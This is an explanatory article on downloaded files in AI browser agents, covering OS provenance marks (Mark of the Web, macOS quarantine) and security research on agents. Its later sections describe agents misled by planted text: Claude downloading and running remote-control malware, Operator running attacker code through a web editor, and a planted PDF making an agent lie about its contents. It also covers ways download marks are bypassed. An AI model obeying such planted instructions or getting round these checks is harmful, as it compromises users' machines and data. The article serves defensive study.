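# Downloaded Files in AI Agent Browsers: Quarantine, Provenance Records and the Decision to Upload

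## How an agent's download moves data between spaces

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser for a user. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by reading pages, clicking, typing, and downloading and uploading files. Commercial examples include ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Claude for Chrome. Many of the tasks people give these agents involve a file, such as a bank statement, a contract or an invoice. When the agent downloads the file, data moves from a website, where the browser controls who may see it, to a disk, where other programs and agents can open it. The agent can then upload the file to a different website.

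*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a browser agent as a loop. At each step, ordinary software converts the current page into input for the model, the model returns one or more actions (go to an address, click, type, finish), and the software carries them out. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model receives the page either as a screenshot or as a text outline in which each button and field has a reference. The browser also holds the session, meaning the cookies and other stored state that websites accept as proof that a request comes from the user. An agent using that browser therefore acts as the user on every site where the user is signed in.

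The harness is the software around the model. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) say in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that the word has no settled definition. They use it for the layer that mediates between the model and its environment. This definition excludes the model's weights and the websites or files the model works on. The harness matters for downloads because it can refuse to perform a click on "Download" that the model proposes.

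Refusal matters because of prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a page or file as an instruction although the user did not write it. The model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. A hostile page can therefore change what the model proposes, but changing the harness's code is much harder.

### The same-origin policy, and why it stops at the disk

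Browsers already separate websites by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. The same page fetched over http and over https therefore belongs to two different origins. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the HTML standard, treats parties that share an origin as trusting each other and parties with different origins as potentially hostile. The resulting rules are called the same-origin policy. When a script on one page asks for data belonging to another page, the browser allows access only if the scheme, host and port all match, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. If a user has a bank and an attacker's site open in neighbouring tabs, the attacker's script cannot read the bank's page.

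*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes browser security as resting on a sandbox, which keeps web content away from the user's device, and the same-origin policy, which keeps sites away from each other within the browser. A saved file is outside both protections. The operating system controls access to it by user account and folder, so any program running under the user's account can open a PDF in the Downloads folder, whichever site it came from. It may also attach a download mark to show that the file came from outside, but the mark does not restore the same-origin check.

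Web standards writers saw this gap long before agents. Under W3C's *Links* (2018), a draft of the HTML specification, a page that offers a download from another origin may trigger a warning unless the server holding the file has labelled it as an attachment. A commenter on Mozilla's bug tracker quoted the specification on the risk that a hostile server could get a user to unknowingly download private data and then upload it to that same server, believing the file had come from there. Neither the download nor the upload breaks the same-origin policy, because a person does both. Wang and colleagues explain that the policy restrains automated flows but not transfers that the user makes and authorises by hand, such as copy and paste. An agent doesn't fit well into either category, because it is software but does the things a user does in the browser.

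### Trust zones and spaces

The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), divided an agentic browser into four trust zones. The chat context is the agent's software on the user's side, with its conversation history. Third-party servers are mainly those that run the model, when another company hosts it. Browsing origins are the websites the user uses, each one a separate zone. The external network is everything else, including attackers' sites and malicious documents. Every tool the agent has moves data between zones, and the firm sorted the dangerous moves into four kinds: untrusted content entering the chat context, private data entering it from a website, data passing from it back into a website, and data passing from it to the external network. The firm then combined these moves into working attacks on several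 agentic browsers, which it did not name.

The map has no zone for the user's disk, and it treats a website as one zone regardless of whose account is open there. Describing a file task requires both a zone for the disk and a way to tell accounts apart. From here on, a space means any place with its own rules on who may read and write, such as a website, a browser profile, the agent's own computer, the user's disk or a company account. A cross-space flow is data moving from one space to another.

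Browser profiles belong on the list of spaces because one product can offer several. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a built-in browser with its own stored state, an extension that works in the user's existing Chrome profile, and a cloud browser that runs remotely. The same request to download a file can start with different logins depending on which browser is used, and the cloud browser handles it on a machine the user doesn't own.

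### One invoice, four crossings

Suppose a user tells an agent to download the March invoice, a PDF, from a supplier's portal and file it in the company's accounting site. The user has accounts on both sites. Before the agent starts, the file exists only on the portal, where the supplier can read and replace it and the customer can read it.

1. *Portal to browser.* The agent finds the link and clicks. The browser sends the request with the user's session cookies, and the portal returns the PDF. Scripts from other origins still cannot read it. The browser can, and so can any extension with access to that page and the harness. Few parties can change the file at this point, but the supplier chose every byte of it, and so did anyone who had managed to put text on the supplier's invoices.

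2. *Browser to disk.* The browser writes the file into the Downloads folder, under a name that the portal can propose. Now any program running under the user's account can read, alter, replace or delete it. Other agents may be able to as well. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview, off by default, in which an agent works under its own account and can get read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the newer preview builds the user picks "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent, and the choice covers all six folders together. Consent to fetch one invoice is then consent to reach everything else in them.

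3. *Disk to the model's context.* To fill in the amount and the due date, the model has to read the invoice, so the harness extracts the text or renders the pages and passes them on. If another company runs the model, the contents go to that company's servers, and Trail of Bits regard data sent there as out of the user's control entirely. The file on disk stays as it was. But its contents now also sit in the agent's interaction history, which Wang and colleagues point out remains available after the agent has moved on to another site. An agent that attached the file unread would skip this crossing, and for some filing jobs that would do.

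4. *Disk to accounting site.* The agent selects the file in an upload field, and the browser sends the bytes under the user's session on that site. The readers are now whoever the company account admits: colleagues, perhaps an outside bookkeeper, and the firm that runs the accounting software. Anyone with editing rights can replace the copy there, and the user cannot reliably call it back. If some program altered the PDF while it sat in Downloads, the altered version is the one the company files.

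At the end, the portal, the disk, the model's context and the accounting site each hold the invoice or its contents, and each has different rules. Deleting one copy leaves the others in place.

Trail of Bits propose applying the same-origin policy to the agent. Their harness would keep a list of the origins that have contributed to the conversation, counting each file as its own origin. While the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. With one origin on the list, it may send requests only to that origin, and with two or more it may send none. In the invoice example, reading the portal page puts one origin on the list, so the agent can no longer send requests to the accounting site. Opening the PDF adds a second origin, after which the agent cannot make any requests at all. The rule would prevent data theft, but it would also prevent the agent from doing the bookkeeping.

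Zverev and colleagues object to the approach because legitimate tasks can require authorised flows between origins. In their test set of 56 ordinary web tasks, 22 require such a flow, but they designed the set to include these, so the share doesn't show how common such tasks are. They also note that staying within one origin doesn't guarantee safety, since an agent could post private account details in a public comment on the same site.

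### Three ways for the invoice to do harm

The downloaded file may be a script or an installer that looks like an invoice, and opening it runs code with the user's privileges. Usually a person or program has to open the file for it to have an effect, but not always. *Behavior of Download File Types in Chrome*, Chromium's guide to classifying files, mentions types such as .local and .manifest that are not dangerous to open but whose presence on the disk may change how other programs behave.

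A downloaded file can also be a valid PDF that is harmless to every program on the machine but contains text that steers the agent. Nothing has to be executed, because the harm starts when the harness puts the file's contents into the model's context. Trail of Bits planted text in a PDF and in a GitHub gist (a text file shared on the web), and got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon or to recommend a company that does not exist. The gist also told the agent to say the document was about species of butterflies if the user asked for a summary. A user who tried to check the document that way would not have learned about the planted instructions.

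The remaining harm is that the contents reach the wrong recipient. The agent may attach a payslip stored next to the invoice, or upload the right invoice to the wrong company's account. This can happen without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a user asking an agent to summarise a page and write the summary into a box on it; if the page embeds a frame from another site, the frame's private contents can end up in the box. An attacker can also cause a leak without an upload. In one of the Trail of Bits attacks, planted instructions made the agent read a person's name from a service where the user was logged in, then open a web address with that name inserted into it. Looking up the address was enough to reveal the name.

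These harms need separate treatment because a defence against one can leave the others untouched. A harness that never runs downloaded files protects against the disguised installer, but not against the sentence in the PDF or the misplaced payslip. A scanner that looks for hostile code is unlikely to flag a sentence of English. One harm can also lead to another. Microsoft warns that malicious content in a document can override an agent's instructions and lead to stolen data or installed malware.

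### What a person brings to the same errand

A human bookkeeper would move the invoice through nearly the same crossings, except that the third would end in the bookkeeper's mind. Existing software relies on that person more than it may appear to. According to Google's *Reflected File Download*, a note on one attack technique, people decide whether to run a file based on the context in which the download began, not where the file was hosted. Chrome also uses human behaviour as evidence. For file types in the middle of Chromium's danger scale, it drops the warning if a user gesture started the download and the user had visited the referring site before the most recent midnight.

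Uploads depend on the person in the same way. Chromium's *Controlling Access to Powerful Web Platform Features* requires direct consent through a file picker before a site can access local files. Microsoft's *Browser Security*, an older explainer, explains that otherwise a page could fill in the upload field itself, hide the form, submit it on loading, and take a file from the user's machine without the user's knowledge.

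Each of these designs treats a click as a sign that a person has looked, but when an agent clicks, nobody may have looked. An agent in the user's own Chrome profile inherits the user's browsing history, and if its clicks register as the user's, both of Chrome's conditions can be met for a download that no person has seen. Human bookkeepers also fall for forged invoices, but few would follow an instruction in an invoice to upload their passport, as an agent might.

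One way to replace that judgment is to write it into the model's prompt. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of web agents that work in teams, includes such a prompt for the agent that handles files. The agent may download only from addresses the user named or reached through navigation the user authorised. It must treat file names, contents and metadata as data, even if a file is called "instructions.txt". It must also hold back files such as "passport.pdf" or "credentials.json" unless the user asked for that specific file. These rules are sensible, but they are only more text in the model's context, and the invoice's contents may outweigh them. Gertler and colleagues distinguish such guidance from an enforced permission rule and say that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

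In one example, a browser agent that does research has two controls on downloaded files. Its sandbox stops it from executing them, and its permission rules make it ask the user before uploading one. Either control can fail while the other works. The agent can upload the wrong PDF even if the sandbox is intact, and an approval prompt cannot contain a program that has already escaped the sandbox.

Even an enforcing harness has less information than the bookkeeper did. It receives a request to click, but Zverev and colleagues observe that the same click tool may follow a link or delete an account, depending on page scripts and the site's servers, which the harness does not control. The harness may also be unable to tell which file is the invoice. *AOHP* (2026), a design for an agent harness built into the operating system, starts from the fact that work across several apps often passes through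 files, such as an attachment saved in one and reused in another, while the system gives the agent no stable record of what its clicks did to storage. The agent may therefore have to infer the invoice's path from a screenshot, whereas the bookkeeper would remember saving the file.

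## Before agents: how operating systems marked and held downloads, 2004 to 2025

For about twenty years, operating systems have let browsers and mail programs attach a record to a downloaded file of where it came from, which other software can read when someone opens the file. Windows did this first, with the Mark of the Web. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, wrote on his personal blog in December 2022 that the mark was "old enough to vote and almost old enough to drink" (text/plain, *Mark-of-the-Web*), which fits a start in about 2004. Apple followed in 2007 with a quarantine attribute, and Linux developers proposed something similar that most programs ignore.

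### What Windows writes beside the invoice

Suppose someone saves the March invoice with Chrome on a Windows machine. Chrome writes the PDF to the disk and then asks Windows to attach a short piece of text to it. The text goes into an alternate data stream, a feature of NTFS (the usual Windows file system) that lets one file name hold several separate bodies of data. Microsoft's *Zone.Identifier Stream Name* gives the stream its name and describes it as simple text. A person who opens the PDF sees none of it, and the PDF's own bytes stay the same. For the invoice the stream would look like this:

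```
[ZoneTransfer]
ZoneId=3
ReferrerUrl=https://portal.supplier.example/invoices
HostUrl=https://portal.supplier.example/files/march.pdf
```

Security checks use the ZoneId line. Its number is one of the zones into which Internet Explorer sorted addresses: 0 for the computer itself, 1 for the local intranet, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the Internet and 4 for restricted sites. By default, Windows marks only files from the Internet and restricted zones, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. HostUrl is the address that delivered the file, and ReferrerUrl is the page that linked to it. Red Canary's *mark of the web bypass* shows the real stream from a downloaded copy of PuTTY, a remote-login program, with the same four lines.

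Microsoft left the addresses out at first, for privacy. Saved web pages have a related mark, an HTML comment that includes the full address, and attackers had used Google to find such comments with user names and passwords in them (Lawrence, text/plain, 2016). Microsoft later decided that the benefit outweighed the risk, and Windows 10 version 1703 added the ReferrerUrl and HostUrl lines in 2017. Firefox did not write them, and in Mozilla's bug report on the problem, *ReferrerUrl and HostUrl are never added to the Zone.Information stream*, a member of Microsoft's Defender team explained that the lines help security staff see where an attack came from and which other downloads may be related, and block accordingly.

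A browser can write the mark in two ways. It can call a Windows function, as Chrome does, and Windows then applies the machine's settings and may scan the file for viruses. Or it can write the mark's text directly, as Firefox does because, according to Mozilla's *Downloads*, the Windows function can hang the application. Mozilla's developers consider the direct method safe with every future version of Windows. Lawrence advises against it, partly because Windows caches recent zone decisions for a while, so a program that checked the file just before Firefox marked it could keep getting the answer "local computer". Either way, the mark depends on the program that downloads the file, because Windows does not mark a file merely because it came over the network.

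Windows bases the ZoneId on the file's address or the referring page, whichever is less trusted, so a file from a trusted site gets a 3 if the link was on an ordinary Internet page. But if the file comes from a site on the Trusted Sites list and there is no referring page, for instance because the user typed the address, Windows writes no mark. Some companies put their own document servers on that list, so a file would get no mark if an agent went straight to its known address on such a server instead of following a link.

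### What happens when someone opens it

A marked file stays in Downloads, unlocked, until something opens it. What happens then depends on the file's type and how it was opened.

When a user double-clicks a downloaded program, such as an installer with an invoice-like name, the request goes through the Windows Shell, the part of Windows behind the desktop and File Explorer. text/plain's *SmartScreen Application Reputation, with Pictures* (2023), which Lawrence last updated in September 2026, describes what happens next. If the file has a mark and its extension is on a built-in list (.exe, .msi, .js and about two dozen others), the Shell checks the file's reputation with SmartScreen, a Microsoft cloud service that covers billions of files. A file with a good reputation runs without a prompt. A known malicious file gets a red block, and an unknown one gets a blue warning. The user can click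 "More info" and then "Run anyway" unless an administrator has set a policy against it.

SmartScreen recognises files by signature and hash, so adding one byte to a malicious program changes its reputation from "malicious" to "unknown". Lawrence says SmartScreen isn't an antivirus. Microsoft Defender Antivirus scans a file's contents and monitors its behaviour, so it can catch a program that SmartScreen has no record of.

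More important for agents, all of this depends on the Windows Shell. A program started from a command prompt or PowerShell goes through a different Windows function, where the mark triggers neither a warning nor a SmartScreen check. Lawrence's 2026 update leaves that unchanged.

Smart App Control, a feature of Windows 11, closes part of the gap. It evaluates all the code that Windows loads, including libraries and scripts, and an unknown unsigned program started from a command prompt fails with an error. It also blocks the Shell from opening marked files of 40 types, including shortcuts, disk images and PowerShell scripts, and the dialog offers no override. But text/plain's *Smart App Control* (2026) explains that the feature starts in an evaluation mode and turns itself on only if it seems to suit the machine. It tends to cause too much friction for developers and businesses, who work with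 unsigned code. Until April 2026, a user who had turned it off couldn't turn it back on.

Word, Excel and PowerPoint open a marked document in Protected View, a read-only mode with most editing functions off. Microsoft's *What is Protected View?* advises readers to stay in this mode if they only need to read the document. Clicking "Enable Editing" turns off Protected View and makes the file a trusted document.

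The other check concerns macros, small programs inside a document. Before 2022, a user who opened a marked file with macros saw a banner with an "Enable Content" button, and one click ran them. Microsoft changed the default in that year, for Office on Windows only. Office now goes through these steps:

1. If the file is in a folder that someone has designated as a Trusted Location, the macros run.
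2. If a publisher that the machine trusts has signed the macros, they run.
3. If the organisation has set a policy on macros, the policy decides.
4. If the user had already enabled content in this file before the change, the macros run.
5. Otherwise Office blocks them and shows a banner that has no enabling button.

A user who still wants the macros has to open the file's Properties and tick "Unblock", which deletes the mark. Determined people can do this, but the change works because they no longer make the decision while the document is open and prompting for a click.

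The invoice itself opens. By default, Windows passes most downloaded files to their programs without a warning and prompts only for high-risk types, as Lawrence explains in text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2024). PDF is on neither SmartScreen's list of file types nor Smart App Control's.

In an exception to this pattern, File Explorer stopped previewing marked files with the security updates of October 14, 2025. Microsoft (2025) explains that a file could contain HTML tags pointing to an outside address. If the user previewed the file, even without running it, fetching that address could leak the user's NTLM hash, a scrambled form of the Windows password that attackers can exploit.

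### macOS: an attribute, an address and a check at first launch

On a Mac the mark is an extended attribute, which is a named piece of metadata that the file system keeps with a file. Its name is com.apple.quarantine, and for the invoice its value might be:

```
0083;69b2c1a0;Safari;3F0C7A52-8E1D-4B6B-9C34-5D2E7A10B6F8
```

The macOS quarantine attribute has four fields: a set of flags, the time of the download in hexadecimal, the program that fetched the file, and an identifier. When a user approves the file, macOS changes the flags. The attribute doesn't include the web address, but the identifier points to an entry in a small database in the user's account, where macOS can keep it. Browsers also put the source and referring addresses into a separate attribute, kMDItemWhereFroms, which Finder shows as "Where from" in the file's information window. macOS therefore stores the security flags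 separately from the record of where the file came from, while Windows puts both in one stream.

Despite the name, macOS leaves a quarantined file unlocked and in place, and Gatekeeper holds it back at launch. According to Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection*, when a user opens an app, plug-in or installer package from outside the App Store, Gatekeeper checks that an identified developer signed it, that Apple has notarised it (scanned it and found no known malicious content), and that nobody has altered it since. Gatekeeper also asks the user to approve the first opening, to make sure they haven't been tricked into running code "they believed to simply be a data file", according to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*.

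Gatekeeper performs the signature checks only on files with the quarantine attribute, according to *macOS Gatekeeper / Quarantine / XProtect* on HackTricks, a community security wiki. Apple says that XProtect, the component that scans for known malware, checks all software when it is first opened, however it arrived. But The Eclectic Light Company's *Can you disable Gatekeeper and XProtect?* (2026) reports that macOS 26 Tahoe may skip this scan for an app that has passed the three other checks.

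macOS is stricter with scripts written by sandboxed apps, which it confines to their own data. According to Apple's developer documentation, quoted in The Eclectic Light Company's *Quarantine* (2019), these apps by default quarantine any executable files they write, including shell scripts, and Gatekeeper blocks those files unless the user launches them from Finder. Apple acknowledges in the same passage that this is a problem for scripts meant for the command line.

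Overriding Gatekeeper has become harder. Until macOS 15 Sequoia, in 2024, a user could Control-click an app to get past the warning. Now the user must open the Privacy & Security settings and press "Open Anyway", and macOS saves the app as an exception. Apple still states on its page that a user can disable Gatekeeper completely. The Eclectic Light Company, a blog on Mac internals, tried this in August 2026 in a virtual machine with macOS 26.6, using both the old command and a configuration profile that Apple documents. The only effect of either method was to let signed apps run without Apple's notarisation, and XProtect's scans stayed on. This was a single test on one version. The blog's *Gatekeeper* index still lists XProtect's data files for the successor, macOS 27 Golden Gate, which was out by late September.

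The invoice also opens normally on a Mac, because a PDF isn't an app, a plug-in or an installer package. It has a quarantine attribute, but no check will act on it.

### Linux: a label that nothing checks

In *Guidelines for extended attributes*, the freedesktop project, which writes shared conventions for Linux desktops, suggests that a program downloading a file store the address in user.xdg.origin.url. Three more attributes record the subject, sender and identifier of the message an email attachment came from, so that someone can trace a saved file back to the message. For email, this describes a file's origin better than either commercial system does. But the list still files these attributes under "proposed" and describes no check that would read them before a file opens.

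Uptake has been poor, partly for the same reason that Microsoft hesitated. According to ArchWiki's *Extended attributes*, Chromium used to write the source and referring addresses but stopped over privacy and security concerns. The command-line downloader curl writes them only if the user asks. Firefox records the address under a different name in the GNOME desktop's metadata system, where a user can look it up with a command. Fifteen years ago BenB, in *[Linux] Store that file was downloaded from the Internet (Extended Attribute user.xdg.origin.url)* asked Mozilla for the freedesktop attribute, citing the warning that Windows users get. The request is still open and tagged as needing a privacy review.

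On Linux, whether a downloaded script can run depends on its file permissions and how someone runs it. The origin attribute has no effect, so an agent whose computer is a Linux machine in the cloud starts with no operating-system mark it can rely on.

### How a mark gets lost

Often the program that downloads a file doesn't mark it. Windows 11 ships with a copy of curl, and files it fetches have no Zone.Identifier stream. The Eclectic Light Company's *Who decides to quarantine files?* (2025) explains that macOS attaches the quarantine attribute only for apps that opt in through a setting or are on a list of exceptions, which Apple maintains and users cannot edit. Safari opts in, and the list covers some BitTorrent clients that don't. Files from curl arrive without the attribute, and so do files unpacked from an archive that curl fetched, which is why malware almost universally uses curl.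 An agent that downloads through a browser gets a marked file, but given a terminal and the same address, it may well use curl and get an unmarked one.

Corporate file services leave similar gaps on purpose. A file that a user downloads from OneDrive or SharePoint through a browser can get a mark, but the same file doesn't get one if it arrives through OneDrive's sync program or is opened with "Open in Desktop App". An attacker who can put a file into a shared folder benefits from the missing mark.

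Copying can strip a mark too. The Windows stream needs NTFS or a file system with the same feature, so an invoice copied to a USB stick formatted with FAT32 loses its mark and doesn't regain it when copied back. Archives are a bigger problem because the files extracted from a marked ZIP are new files, and the program that unpacks them has to copy the mark over. Lawrence tested popular tools in 2016 and found that Windows Explorer, WinRAR and WinZip passed the mark on, while 7-Zip and IZArc didn't do so reliably. Later versions of 7-Zip made it an option. Digital Detective's *Forensic Analysis of the Zone.Identifier Stream* found that Explorer gives every extracted file a mark whose ReferrerUrl points to the archive, so an investigator can trace the file to its source.

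Windows removes some marks by design, as when a user ticks "Unblock", which deletes the mark permanently. Lawrence noted in 2023 that Windows 11 also removes the Zone.Identifier stream after SmartScreen has checked a program that the user starts from the Shell. This spares the user a second prompt, but it also deletes the file's own record of its source for exactly those programs that someone has run.

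If a browser saves a file under its final name before marking it, another program can open the file while it is still unmarked. Lawrence recommends downloading into a folder with a random name, marking the file there, and only then moving it to its expected place. A harness that watches the Downloads folder and picks up new files would need the same precaution.

Even an intact mark fails if the program reading it gets the rules wrong. Before Microsoft fixed CVE-2024-21412 in February 2024, the code that opens Internet shortcuts looked only for the stream and didn't ask Windows for the file's zone. A shortcut on an attacker's server had no stream, so Windows didn't show an important warning. eSecurity Planet's *Windows Remote Assistance Flaw Bypasses Mark of the Web* covers a newer case that Microsoft has since patched, and according to Appaloosa Scout's *CVE-2026-64708*, Apple closed a way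 to bypass file quarantine in macOS 26.6.

### Two archive tools

The 7-Zip flaw CVE-2025-0411 shows how an attacker can benefit when files lose the mark. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-0411* (2025), 7-Zip did not pass the mark on when a user extracted files from a specially made archive that had it. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-0411* describes how the attack worked by putting one archive inside another. Windows treated the extracted files as local, so it did not apply the checks that depend on the mark.

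Attackers found this flaw before the developer did. In late September 2024, Trend Micro's threat hunters saw them using it to install SmokeLoader, a program that loads other malware. The targets were Ukrainian and included a city council and a car factory, according to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercrooks exploiting 7-Zip zero-day vulnerability (CVE-2025-0411)* (2025). The attackers emailed them from real Ukrainian government accounts they had taken over, so checking the sender wouldn't have helped much. Igor Pavlov, 7-Zip's creator, released the fix in version 24.09 on November 30, 2024, and the flaw became public in January 2025.

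CVE-2025-31334, a flaw in WinRAR, took effect later, when the user started the program. The program on the disk still had its mark, but if the user started it from WinRAR through a symbolic link (a file that only points to another file), WinRAR ignored the mark and no warning appeared. Version 7.11 fixed this in 2025. Creating such a link on Windows normally requires administrator rights, which made the flaw harder to exploit, and the reports that accompanied the fix mentioned no attacks.

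Both flaws required the victim to open something. The mark served only to prompt Windows to interrupt the victim, and the attackers gained only a way to avoid that interruption.

### What the marks take for granted

These systems were designed on the assumption that a person opens the file. The Windows warnings are part of the Shell, macOS releases quarantined scripts when a user launches them from Finder, and Gatekeeper's prompt is meant to catch a user who has misunderstood what the file is. An agent with a terminal can bypass these safeguards without any hostile intent. When it starts a program from the command line on Windows, no prompt appears unless Smart App Control is on. An agent that works the whole desktop by mouse does get the prompt, but may click "Run anyway" itself. Lawrence found that in one mode of App Control for Business, Microsoft's tool for restricting which programs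 a company's machines may run, clicking "Run anyway" on an unknown file has the same effect as a good reputation from SmartScreen. The assumption still mostly holds for an agent confined to a browser with no way to start programs.

These checks are also based on the assumption that the danger lies in running a program, so they go by file type and let a PDF or plain text file pass. Protected View is the nearest thing to a check on reading, but it restricts everything except reading, since the words in a document do nothing by themselves when a person reads them. But words alone can change what a model does, as the planted sentences in the Trail of Bits tests showed, and instruction files planted in the Downloads folder became a separate problem in 2026. A harness could avoid treating text from a marked file as instructions. It would have to check the mark itself, because software that extracts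 text from a PDF normally does not need to, and handle all the files that lost their marks along the way.

Finally, the mark gives a file one level of trust for every user and task. An invoice from a supplier of ten years and an installer from a site the user saw once both get ZoneId 3. Exceptions are just as broad. Microsoft warns that adding a trusted site for the sake of Office macros gives the whole site extra permissions elsewhere, and that trusting a publisher applies across Windows. People made up for this crude system by knowing what they were doing and why. An agent may handle the same PDF in several tasks, and it can be right to file the invoice in the accounts but wrong to take a new bank account number from it. The mark has no field for the task, the logged-in account, or whether the user or the agent chose the link.

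The mark also has no field for who may see the file's contents. SmartScreen and Gatekeeper protect the machine from the file and play no part in deciding whether to send it somewhere else. When the agent uploads the invoice to the accounting site, the browser sends the PDF's bytes and leaves the stream on the disk. A colleague who then downloads the invoice gets a new mark with the accounting site in HostUrl and no trace of the supplier's address. Without a provenance record that follows the file, a document from an outsider looks as if the company's own accounts department had produced it.

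## 2024 to 2025: the first agents that downloaded and ran files

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a beta feature that let its model Claude operate a whole computer. *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) describes the sample version that Anthropic supplied for Linux. Claude saw the screen through screenshots, controlled the mouse and keyboard, and could run shell commands, which are typed instructions that start programs and change files. The download protections of the previous twenty years left the last decision to a person, but this agent could download a file, remove whatever blocked it from running, and run it within one task.

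### The support tool that Claude launched

Within days of the release, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether text on a web page could get Claude to install a small program that puts the computer running it under the control of a remote server. *ZombAIs*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, describes the test.

In his first pages, Rehberger asked Claude to fetch the program with a shell command. Claude refused, citing the untrusted address. Rehberger then wrote a page with a single sentence, in which he called the program a support tool and asked the computer to download and launch it. Claude clicked the link in Firefox. When it couldn't find the file, it ran a command to search for it, then gave the file permission to run and started it. This gave Rehberger's server control of the machine.

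The first safeguard was Claude's own judgment. Claude refused to download the program through the shell but downloaded the same program by mouse click, so the refusal seems to have depended on how the request looked rather than on what would happen.

The next barrier was Linux's refusal to run a newly saved program until someone marks the file as executable. On an ordinary desktop, that step shows that a person wants to run the program, but here Claude did it as part of its task. The machine then let the program contact a server unrelated to any of the user's tasks. A firewall that allowed only approved addresses would have cut the program off from its controller, and might have blocked the download too. Rehberger's account mentions no point at which the software stopped to ask a person. A firewall or a required confirmation would have worked even though Claude had not recognised the attack.

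In the newsletter *UL NO. 456*, Miessler doubted that the demonstration was prompt injection, arguing that the page told the agent to run a program and the agent is designed to follow instructions, so it showed only that computers will follow dangerous instructions. The objection has some merit, because if the user only asks an agent to open a page, the page's request can look like the task. But the user didn't write the request, which is the usual test for prompt injection, and the machine is compromised whichever term is used.

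Ten months later, in August 2025, the same sentence from Rehberger made another agent, OpenHands, install and run remote-control malware, according to Willison's *The Summer of Johann*. Developers have since replaced the models used in both cases several times.

### A terminal makes download marks optional

Rehberger's program came through a browser, which on Windows or a Mac would probably have marked it as a download. But an agent with a terminal can download the same file with curl, which doesn't add the mark, and run it from the command line. By default, Windows then doesn't show the warning that depends on the mark.

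An agent may not need to download malware to run it. Rehberger points out that Claude could write malware in C, compile it and run it. Under the operating system's rules, the program would correctly have no download mark because it was made on that machine, but the instructions for making it could have come from a hostile page.

Commands can also do damage without leaving a file. ClickFix is a trick in which a web page persuades people to paste a command into a terminal, often by claiming it will fix a problem. Embrace the Red's *AI ClickFix* describes a version for agents, in which a page led a computer-use agent to open a terminal, paste a command and run it. The agent rarely refused. Newer models have fallen for similar tricks. veganmosfet (2026), in *[UPDATE] The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 and Gpt-5.6-Sol*, asked terminal agents only to summarize a code repository, and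 they downloaded and ran untrusted code.

A missing mark is therefore weak evidence of where a file came from on a machine where an agent has a terminal. The file may be the user's own work, or the agent may have fetched it a minute ago. The harness could try to tell these apart by logging every command that can fetch or create a file, but this is hard because almost any script can do either. It could instead monitor the machine's network connection, which would catch downloads made by any program, including curl and the browser. But web traffic is usually encrypted, so without extra measures the log would show which server the machine contacted but not which file it received.

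### Operator and the harmless spreadsheet

Taking away the terminal doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI's Operator was a browser agent that worked in a hardened copy of Chromium inside a container, an isolated environment on a server. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, got it to run their code using only the browser. They work at Microsoft and reported the flaw to OpenAI before publishing. The chain went like this:

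1. The agent read a forum post that passed for a helpful tip. The post recommended a text editor that runs in the browser.
2. The agent installed the editor as a progressive web app, a website that the browser installs much like a desktop program. The editor could then read and write files on the container's disk through the File System Access API, a browser feature made for this purpose.
3. With the editor, the agent saved two short text files in a folder where the Linux desktop keeps settings for its applications. One described a new "application" that was really a command chosen by the attackers. The other told the desktop to use that application for a common type of data file.
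4. The agent downloaded an ordinary public table, a list of US states, and clicked on it in the browser's download tray. The desktop looked up how to open a file of that type and ran the attackers' command.

The only file the agent downloaded was a harmless list of states. A virus scanner would have passed it, and so would any rule based on its type or source. The dangerous files were documents that someone had saved to disk from an editor, and they did nothing until the agent opened an unrelated file. A harness that held every new item in the Downloads folder for inspection would have held the harmless list.

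Jones and colleagues recommend defenses at several steps of the chain. Browser administrators can disable or restrict the File System Access API with two Chromium policy settings. Agents should not be able to install web apps, or the apps should see only virtual folders with no permissions on the host. The system should refuse any write to sensitive folders, such as the one for application settings. It should also handle file types and application entries in a virtual layer, so that no file the agent writes can change what the real desktop launches. They also want systems to distinguish a user's action from one that a model took because of something it read, particularly for downloading and running files. Browsers had relied on clicks to make that distinction, but the agent itself made the click in the download tray.

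According to the paper, OpenAI has since strengthened the sandbox, blocked access to sensitive paths, and begun filtering the creation of files that could make lasting changes to the system. Those fixes stop the third step. The paper doesn't mention whether OpenAI also turned off the file API or app installation, which would stop the second step. Blocking the folder is a narrower fix that leaves web editors usable, but it works only if someone has listed every folder whose contents the desktop acts on.

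Jones and colleagues report the same classes of weakness in other computer-use agents, which they describe as internal deployments and don't name. This is good evidence that the flaw was not peculiar to Operator, but the paper gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often such a chain would have succeeded. Confirmation prompts didn't break the chain because the model itself determined which actions were sensitive enough to need one, and none of the steps looked sensitive.

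### Giving the agent its own computer

Since Operator ran in a container, the attackers' command also ran there and not on a user's laptop. OpenAI took the same approach with its next agent. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) describes an agent with its own virtual computer, which has a visual browser, a text browser and a terminal. The agent could download a file from the web, change it with a terminal command, and view the result in the browser. OpenAI limited the terminal's network access but still judged the agent riskier overall than Operator, because it had more tools and would reach more users.

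ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser, which also runs on a separate computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser can't use the open tabs, history, saved passwords, cookies or extensions of the browser on the user's device. One of the page's sample tasks, reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software, is similar to the errand with the March invoice.

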